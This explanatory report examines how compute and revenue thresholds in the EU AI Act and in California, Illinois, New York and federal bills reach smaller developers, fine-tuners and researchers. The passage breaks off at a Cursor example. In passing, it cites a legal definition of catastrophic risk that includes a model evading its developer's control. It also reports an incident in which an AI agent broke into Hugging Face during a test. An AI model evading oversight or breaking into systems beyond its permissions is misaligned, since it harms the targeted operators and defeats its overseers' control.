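# AI regulation thresholds that capture actors they were not aimed at

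## What a regulatory threshold does, and how it can catch the wrong people

Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have enacted laws with special duties for the few laboratories that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company that downloads such a model and adapts it to answer customers' questions may fall under one of these laws too, depending on the threshold legislators set for who must comply.

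*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which regulators compare a quantity with a fixed value and give closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. In its examples from ordinary regulation, a US business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue is exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve watches banks with $250 billion or more in assets especially closely.

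Laws need thresholds because most risks increase gradually, while a legal duty either applies or does not. A bank with $249 billion in assets threatens the financial system about as much as one with $251 billion, but the extra scrutiny has to start at some size.

The quantity in a rule is nearly always a stand-in for what worries the legislator. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, examined the US rule of the time that barred airline pilots from flying after they turned 60. If the aim is to retire pilots once the risk of letting them fly outweighs the cost of replacing them, age is a poor measure. The rule grounds many pilots who should go on flying and may let some fly who should not. Diver compared it with two alternatives. One bars any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident", which sounds closer to the aim but means different things to different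 readers. The other uses long tables of factors such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight, which might sort pilots accurately but would be tedious to apply. Exempting unusually fit pilots over 60 would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to define "fit".

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even in cases where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds onto it, but an officer who waived it for every careful teenager would no longer be applying a rule. Nearly every threshold covers some harmless people, so that alone is not a strong objection to one. It is more useful to ask how many it covers and whether a different threshold would do better.

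### What the AI lines measure

Most AI-specific thresholds so far use training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that went into training a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer gradually adjusts as it works through training data. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

One Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, would occupy some 53,000 of these processors for a week, and a run of 10^26, the threshold in the state laws, would need ten times as many. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $7 million for the smaller run and $70 million for the larger, based on a rental rate that they call rather optimistic.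 *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), puts the larger run above $100 million. At either price, a compute threshold also separates developers by wealth, which Heim and Koessler consider a merit because it can spare start-ups, small businesses and academic researchers. This protection weakens over time because the computing that a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, which brings smaller organisations within reach of a fixed threshold.

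The argument for treating compute as a sign of danger is that more compute lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, then testing the model itself to decide which safeguards its developer must adopt.

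Some common practices, such as fine-tuning, weaken the chain further. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data or feedback, as the customer-service company would do to adapt the model it downloaded. It usually takes about 1% of the compute of the original training run, yet fine-tuning and similar improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler still advise against counting fine-tuning compute toward the threshold, because downstream developers fine-tune the same model over and over, and a rule that measured each version afresh would burden far more people. Leaving it out spares the fine-tuners but ignores whatever ability they add.

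An open-weight model has trained parameters that other people can download and change, so the original developer does not choose who fine-tunes it. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can reproduce much of the larger one's behaviour with a fraction of the compute, so it may fall well below a threshold that the larger model crossed.

### Two errors and one line

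A rule is over-inclusive when it covers actors who do not pose the risk it was written for, and under-inclusive, or has a gap, when it misses actors who do. The table uses ten hypothetical developers to show how the two errors relate. A dash marks a developer that the threshold classifies correctly.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Poses the risk? | Line at 10^24 | Line at 10^25 | Line at 10^26 |
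|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: university group | 1 × 10^23 | no | – | – | – |
| B: customer-service start-up | 5 × 10^23 | no | – | – | – |
| C: small firm, model skilled at hacking | 2 × 10^24 | yes | – | gap | gap |
| D: translation company | 4 × 10^24 | no | over-inclusion | – | – |
| E: search company | 7 × 10^24 | no | over-inclusion | – | – |
| F: mid-sized AI laboratory | 3 × 10^25 | yes | – | – | gap |
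| G: car maker | 6 × 10^25 | no | over-inclusion | over-inclusion | – |
| H: large AI laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | yes | – | – | – |
| I: film studio | 3 × 10^26 | no | over-inclusion | over-inclusion | over-inclusion |
| J: largest AI laboratory | 6 × 10^26 | yes | – | – | – |
| **Errors** | | | 4 over, 0 gaps | 2 over, 1 gap | 1 over, 2 gaps |

Raising the threshold exempts dangerous developers as well as harmless ones. No threshold avoids both errors, because the order of these ten developers by compute does not match their order by danger. Any threshold low enough to cover C also covers D, E, G and I.

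The best line depends on how bad a gap is compared with a needless inclusion. If a gap is *w* times as bad, a line's total harm is the number of over-inclusions plus *w* times the number of gaps. From the lowest line to the highest, the totals are 4, 2 + *w* and 1 + 2*w*. The lowest line is best if missing a dangerous developer is more than twice as bad as burdening a harmless one, the highest is best if it is less bad, and the middle one is best in between. People who agree on every fact in the table can still disagree about the line, and someone who fears mass casualties will tolerate a good deal of over-inclusion.

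### Compute, capability and activity

A capability threshold is a line set by what a model can do, as shown by tests. It tracks danger more directly than a compute threshold, because compute is linked to capability only through training error. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, and good tests of broad ability are hard to build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that neither kind of threshold can replace the other, because compute can identify models that need a closer look but is too rough a measure to decide whether something risky may go ahead.

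An activity threshold applies to anyone who does a certain thing, such as modifying a model or putting it on the market. The EU's AI Act uses one in its definition of a provider, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". The definition doesn't depend on size, so a two-person company becomes a provider by the same act as a global one. This makes activity thresholds the most likely way for a small actor to take on a large actor's role.

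A law can also combine thresholds, and its scope then depends on whether it joins them with "or" or "and". The LawAI paper gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The May 2024 draft covered models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP *or* on enough compute to be expected to match such a model's 2024 performance. The second test was meant to keep the bill from missing equally capable models as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered only models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP *and* at a computing cost above $100 million. The cost test excluded no one at the time, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million, but it would have exempted developers once the price fell below that. Within three months, the amendments had shifted the bill from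 guarding against covering too few models to guarding against covering too many.

### Whom the legislature had in mind

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers people who do not pose the danger it addresses. Whether legislators meant to cover those people is a separate question. A start-up that no legislator had heard of may build a dangerous model, and covering it would be unforeseen but welcome. Legislators may also cover harmless developers on purpose, to be sure of missing nobody. Showing that a law captures someone it was not aimed at therefore requires evidence that its wording covers that person and that the legislative record indicates it was aimed at someone else.

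Some parts of the record count for more than others. Findings or a statement of purpose inside the statute count most, because the legislature voted on them. In EU law, the recitals, which are numbered explanations before the articles, serve a similar purpose. An analysis that committee staff wrote for members is good evidence if the bill did not change much afterwards. A sponsor's speech is evidence of what one legislator wanted, or wanted people to hear. In comments on a draft of the California report, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of LawAI recommended purpose clauses as one way to help whoever later has to update a definition.

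Drafts and exemptions offer indirect evidence of whom a law was aimed at. The final SB 1047 also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million. Its drafters had plainly thought about fine-tuners and chosen to reach only the very large ones, so a company above that line could hardly have called itself an accidental target.

Even with a good record, people dispute whether the target was meant to stay fixed. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that a line drawn for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, against the "original intention". Maldonado's evidence for that intention is that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023. The LawAI paper similarly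 reads the figure as a step beyond anything then known. On this view, older models should drop out of scope as newer ones pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a moving definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

By contrast, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 set a fixed level of ability. It tied coverage to what a 10^26-FLOP model could do *in 2024*, so it would have covered every later model that reached that level, however many there were. If that was the aim, two hundred covered models need not be a mistake. The complaint that a threshold has outgrown its purpose is strong only if legislators wanted a moving target, and the number 10^26 alone does not show whether they did.

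Companies with money at stake take such questions to court. In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined "small electric motor", a term in an energy-efficiency statute, to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to agencies in such cases, and would choose the reading they found more faithful to the statute.

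Gaps in a rule raise the same doubt. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a small liberty, while using the rule to turn away bears seems a larger claim of power, because whoever wrote it may have left bears out deliberately. On Schauer's account, much of the argument over gaps is about how far to presume that a legislature meant to leave out whatever it did not mention.

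### Who stands near the lines

Four groups come close to these thresholds without conducting giant training runs. Fine-tuners train an existing model further. Downstream businesses build someone else's model into a product or sell it under their own brand. Researchers, many of them at universities, train and alter models to study them, and often publish the results. Evaluators are outside testers who look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes by deliberately getting a model to misbehave. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want different duties for a model's first developer and for a company that later modifies it. They also favour safe harbours, which are legal protections, for outside evaluators.

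Members of these groups often have to work out their own legal position. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found that only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million descriptive pages mentioned the EU law in a relevant way. Nine of those claimed that the law, or part of it, did not apply. One owner reasoned that the model was exempt because it fell short of 10^23 FLOP, and attributed that figure to the Act, although it appears only in non-binding guidance from the European Commission. The lack of mentions proves little, since owners may handle compliance elsewhere, and one mistaken page does not show that the mistake is common. But it is the sort of mistake that the LawAI paper expects from unclear scope, which leads some companies to do more than the law requires and others to unintentionally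 do less.

Evidence on how often thresholds reach these groups, and what might be done about it, comes from the wording of the laws and the cases that test it, counts of the models and companies above each threshold, technical studies of what compute and capability tests measure, the longer record of environmental and chemical regulation, and arguments over changing the thresholds.

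## Who the compute thresholds in AI law cover

In EU guidance, a training run of 10^23 FLOP is enough to suggest that a developer has built a general-purpose AI model. Laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times higher. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000. A university department could pay that, so small developers are far more likely to meet a compute threshold in Europe. The state laws raise the narrower problem of what happens to a small firm or non-profit that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP.

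### The EU's lines at 10^23 and 10^25

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition contains no number, and a developer can't easily tell from it whether a given model qualifies. The European Commission, which alone enforces this part of the Act, supplied a number in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Training compute above 10^23 FLOP is an "indicative criterion" of a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language (including speech and computer code) or can generate images or video from text.

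The figure derives from a recital of the Act that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on "a large amount of data". The recital does not define "large". Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so the Commission used compute to combine the two criteria and set the threshold at the amount typically needed to train a billion-parameter model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press article, the Commission's experts worked from eight reference models that took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so at least one of them falls below the threshold.

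A model's actual abilities can override the criterion. In the Commission's examples, a text model trained on broad web data with 10^24 FLOP is probably general-purpose. A model that used the same compute only to learn to transcribe speech is not, although it generates text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold, because it does one narrow job. The Commission reaches the same result for models that read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged pictures or set lyrics to music. A chess program or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't meet the criterion, since it generates neither language nor pictures. An unusually able model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

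Among the ten hypothetical developers in the table above, the translation company, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would probably not be covered, but it would first have to satisfy itself that its model does nothing well except translate. The threshold was supposed to spare small firms this kind of judgment about capability. The customer-service start-up, at 5 × 10^23, would be covered if it had trained its own general text model and put it on the EU market. The university group, at exactly 10^23, is not covered because the criterion is *more* than 10^23.

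The European Commission's AI Office suggested in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) that any model able to generate text or images be presumed general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines, published three months later, raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. According to a footnote, the Commission made the change because the earlier reference list included several models below 10^23 FLOP that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and it considered these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

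The Commission was unusually clear that it did not mean to cover academic groups, but it raised the threshold for everyone instead of exempting them. As a result, a company selling a model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP now falls below the threshold too. A university whose general text model took 2 × 10^23 FLOP is still above it and has to rely on other parts of the Act, such as the exclusion of models used only for research before they reach the market.

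The AI Office's draft listed a model trained only on computer code as an example of a model out of scope, on the ground that coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final version omits this example, and a footnote counts code as text. Developers of code-only models can still argue that their models are narrow, but they can no longer cite the AI Office's example.

The European Commission's summary page, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), may also mislead readers, because it presents the criterion as if it were the definition, without the word "indicative" and without the exceptions. A transcription company that read only this page would conclude that it was covered. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a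 developer near the threshold would be unwise to ignore them.

A provider whose model crosses the lower threshold must keep technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

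The heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a threshold set in the Act itself. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk, although a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below it. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. Neither EU threshold has a revenue test, so a ten-person company above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as Google.

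### From an executive order to three state laws

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, treats the order and the EU Act as two versions of the same device, a compute threshold that selects models for scrutiny such as reporting and evaluation. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 figure, but three state legislatures adopted it after the federal government dropped it.

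California's SB 53 sets its coverage through four definitions, which Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces in full. A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A weather model therefore does not qualify, however much compute its training used. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The meaning of that phrase could be disputed when one company modifies another's model.

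A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained such a model, or has started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. Because intended use counts, the definition covers a company that is a third of the way through a planned run and hasn't yet trained anything above 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

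Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses nearly the same wording but leaves out the words about intention. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. This probably covers someone who has started training a model that has not yet used 10^26 operations, since otherwise the word "initiates" would add nothing.

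The Illinois definition of a person includes individuals, partnerships, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". It therefore covers a non-profit laboratory on the same terms as a company.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and contained a floor of $100 million in computing cost. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both in favour of California's language. Removing the distillation clause makes a small model that imitates a frontier model more likely to fall outside the law, but removing the cost floor, which resembled the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, keeps developers covered however cheap computing becomes. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, according to National Law Review, a legal publisher, so being headquartered in another state does not by itself exempt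 a developer.

All three laws define catastrophic risk in virtually the same way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's alert. The Illinois definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

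That definition affects what the duties require, but not who has them. If the film studio in the earlier table trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer even if the model could not help anyone do any of these things. Unlike a provider under the EU Act, the studio could not contest its status by arguing that the model has modest abilities.

### What a small developer above the line must do

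Frontier developers below the $500 million test have fewer duties, which the Illinois text sets out most fully. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report can be short, but it must give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. The developer may include this in the technical summary that companies usually publish with a model.

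Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or stop employees who work on safety incidents from reporting serious dangers, and it must tell those employees about their right to report. For a non-profit with forty staff, this is a modest burden in ordinary times, mostly a web page and a posted notice. The 72-hour deadline is harder to meet because someone must be able to recognise a reportable incident at short notice.

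Large frontier developers must do all this and more. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, include summaries of their risk assessments in each transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and every year they must file a disclosure statement and hire an independent auditor. The audit requirement was new among the state laws, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, another law firm's summary. New York divides the duties in much the same way. It requires transparency and incident reports from every frontier developer, and also requires frameworks, registration and risk summaries from large ones.

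The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but summaries disagree on when some of its duties begin. McDermott gives 1 January 2028 for both "transparency reporting" and audits. In the bill's text, the 2028 date applies to the framework and the audit, and the disclosure statement has its own date of 1 January 2027. The section on transparency reports has no date of its own, so the basic report, like incident reports, should be due from the day the Act takes effect. This reading relies on the text the Senate passed, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a legislative tracking record, lists no later amendment in the House. On this reading, all of a small developer's duties would begin in 2027, while the heaviest duties of its largest competitors would not begin until 2028.

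Revenue is an imperfect way to sort developers. The test counts the whole corporate group's gross revenue from any source, so if the film studio belonged to a media company with $2 billion in ticket sales, it would be a large frontier developer even if its model earned nothing. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in sales would be in the lighter tier, because investment is not revenue. The second case seems more worrying, since such a laboratory may well be building something more dangerous than the studio is.

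### The federal bills

Congress has considered several versions of a national law and passed none. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which used the same 10^26 figure. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's binding requirements applied to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which would have faced an outside audit every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

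The sponsors then broke the draft into smaller bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. News accounts of its coverage differ. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. But Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, an article on a policy-tracking company's website, describes a threshold of 10^26 operations, with tiers that depend on the developer's size. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the same figure. Compute therefore seems to decide who is covered, as it does in the states, but federal officials could change the threshold by rule, without new legislation.

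That power matters because it is unsettled whether stronger state laws would survive the federal bill. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary under which stronger state laws would survive, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month. If federal officials later raised their threshold while the states kept 10^26, a developer could fall outside the federal law but still count as a frontier developer under Illinois law.

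Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), does not use a FLOP threshold. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. Training must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud-computing prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because the bill counts only revenue from the system itself, a film studio offering a free model would not be covered.

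None of this is law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

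| Law | Line | Second filter | Duties | Named exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output (guidance only) | The model must really be general | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Research and prototyping before release; open-source models, from documentation only |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 FLOP | None by company size | The above, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Providers can contest the presumption |
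| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | $500 million group revenue | Strictest rules for large developers only | Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Above 10^26 operations | $500 million group revenue | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: framework, registration, risk summaries | Qualifying research at accredited New York colleges and universities |
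| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Above 10^26 operations | $500 million group revenue | All: transparency and incident reports, whistleblower rules. Large: framework and audit (from 2028), disclosure statement, fee | Sharing a model mainly for research, development or evaluation is not deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations, adjustable by rule | Developer's size | Incident reports; framework for large developers; licensed outside verifiers for the very largest | Lightest duties for firms that only use others' tools |
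| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million in training compute | $500 million earned from the system | Shutdown ability, incident reports | Incidents during structured testing |

### The stated targets and the wording

How far these laws reach beyond their intended targets depends partly on the threshold. The EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold is deliberately broad. The European Commission wrote that it wanted a test simple enough to limit the burden on "the many actors" who would have to check their own position, and it promised to look for other criteria that smaller actors could use easily. A small company that turns out to be a provider of a general-purpose model can object to the cost of complying, but it can hardly claim that its case was unforeseen. The academic groups have a stronger claim to be unintended targets, because the Commission wrote that it did not have models like theirs in mind.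 The 10^25 threshold has a narrower aim, since the Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

The Illinois record contains less evidence of whom legislators meant to cover. The Act has no findings or statement of purpose. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of covered companies, but that is the reporter's interpretation. The governor's remark about leading the nation in "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" doesn't identify anyone. The law firm Shumaker, in its alert *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, expects the Act to cover a handful of developers today and possibly more as computing gets cheaper, but this forecast of the Act's effect is little evidence of what legislators wanted.

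A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly does contain findings. One is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Read loosely, this suggests that Illinois drafters meant to leave small companies alone for now, which would make a start-up above 10^26 operations an accidental target. But "smaller" may just mean companies that train smaller models, which would be consistent with the compute threshold. The finding would also carry little weight in a dispute over SB 315 because it belongs to a different bill.

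The structure of SB 315 is better evidence of whom the legislature meant to cover. The bill has one list of duties for frontier developers and a longer one for large frontier developers, and LegiScan's short summary also distinguishes the two. If the legislature had wanted to reach only companies the size of OpenAI, it could have put the revenue test in the definition of a frontier developer. The law therefore covers small firms and non-profits above 10^26 operations on purpose, at least as a category. The film studio with the harmless model is more likely to be covered by accident, since nothing in the Act suggests that anyone considered such a case.

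A bill's wording can also miss its apparent target. Representative Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. As drafted, the bill might not have covered that breach. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

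### From coverage to enforcement

A statute's text determines who can breach it, but enforcement depends on budgets, priorities and the available penalties. The penalties in these laws are lighter for small developers than the definitions suggest. In Illinois, the main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. National Law Review describes the same limit in New York. A non-profit that files its incident report a week late has broken the Illinois Act, but the section on civil penalties doesn't apply to it.

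There has been little enforcement so far. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, although New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

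The text of the Illinois Act leaves some doubt about whom it covers. It sets a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Act defines "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", so a hospital running a licensed model on its own servers might fairly be said to operate one. A court would probably reject that reading, because the fine concerns statements that the section requires only from large frontier developers. The hospital's lawyer would still have to work through that argument before advising that the fine doesn't apply.

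## When fine-tuning another company's model makes a firm its developer

A company that fine-tunes a licensed model changes its parameters, unlike a hospital that only runs the model on its own servers. Two companies have then trained the version that customers use, and lawmakers have to decide whether the second counts as a developer with duties of its own. The European Commission decides by comparing how much compute each company used. California's statute has two clauses that support different answers, and on one reading a holiday-rental company that fine-tunes a chatbot could be a frontier developer.

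### The one-third rule

According to a recital of the AI Act, a company can turn a general-purpose model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it, but the Act has no test for when this has happened. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier (a company or person who changes a model that someone else trained) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most companies would struggle to judge that, so the Commission added an indicative criterion, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

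Whether fine-tuning creates a new provider depends first on who did it. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model or hires a contractor to do so, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and no one else becomes a provider. Fine-tuning through an online service is harder to classify because the customer chooses the data while the original provider keeps the parameters. The Commission advises that control of the parameters may be an important factor.

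The company then estimates the compute used for its fine-tuning and for training the base model. It can multiply the number of processors by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity in use. For many language models, it can instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and then by six. The Commission accepts any method the company believes is accurate to within 30%. If the company's estimate for its fine-tuning is more than a third of the base model's, the company is presumably a provider.

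Training a base model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the line is at a third of that, 10^24 FLOP. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated, a modifier would have to spend about $700,000 on computing to reach it. Typical fine-tuning, at about 1% of the original compute, would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP and cost roughly $20,000.

The Commission chose a ratio because compute grows with the size of the model as well as with the amount of data. Fine-tuning on the same documents takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would arbitrarily reach people who modify large models first. With a ratio, model size cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer, and few come close. *Defending Compute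 Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) plots three families of fine-tuned models, and in all of them fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute.

### When the base model's compute is unknown

The modifier can't do this calculation without knowing how much compute the base model took. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloaded model, but its developer may never have published the amount of training data. Alibaba, for instance, did not disclose the compute used to train its Qwen models, according to *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025), an article on the legal website Lawfare. Open-weight models are the easiest to modify, and their developers probably often withhold this information because the Act exempts qualifying open-source providers from writing documentation for companies that build on their models.

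If a firm modifying a model cannot reasonably know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission applies a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

If the developer in the example had not disclosed the number of tokens, and its model was not a systemic-risk model, the threshold would fall from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, thirty times lower, for the same model and the same modification. The lower threshold is 1.1% of the base model's compute, close to what a typical fine-tune uses. Typical fine-tuning would cross it for any base model whose compute is undisclosed and between about 3.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. At the top of that range, not disclosing the compute lowers the threshold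 a hundredfold.

A modifier could try to avoid the fallback by estimating the original model's training compute. Suppose it can work out that the developer used somewhere between 2 and 15 trillion tokens. That range is far too wide for a 30% margin, so the fallback would seem to apply, even though a third of the lowest estimate is 4 × 10^23 FLOP, twelve times the fallback. A sensible regulator might let the modifier use the lowest plausible figure, but the guidelines don't provide for this. Because the compute figure is only indicative, the modifier could also return to the underlying test and argue that a 1% fine-tune did not change the model significantly.

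If those arguments fail, the firm becomes a provider, but a recital limits its duties to the modification. It need only document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added. For a company that fine-tuned a model on its own customer-service transcripts, these documents might total a few pages. A firm based outside the EU would generally also have to appoint a representative there.

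The guidelines contain no such limit when the base is a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, so the modifier must notify it within two weeks and take on the evaluation, risk, incident and cybersecurity duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how a modification of that size would change the risk. This is convincing when the modification used a third of the original compute, but less so under the fallback, because 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be only about 3% of the original compute if the base was trained with an undisclosed 10^26 FLOP.

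Raising the 10^25 threshold could make more firms count as developers of the models they fine-tune. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. If the threshold rose to 10^26, a base model trained with an undisclosed 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The fallback for firms modifying it would then drop from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, though those firms would have lighter duties. The Commission could avoid this by revising the lower fallback at the same time.

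### Cursor's Composer 2

The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the one-third criterion at first and called it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Eight months after the guidelines came out, an American company released a model that seems to exceed the one-third threshold by a wide margin.

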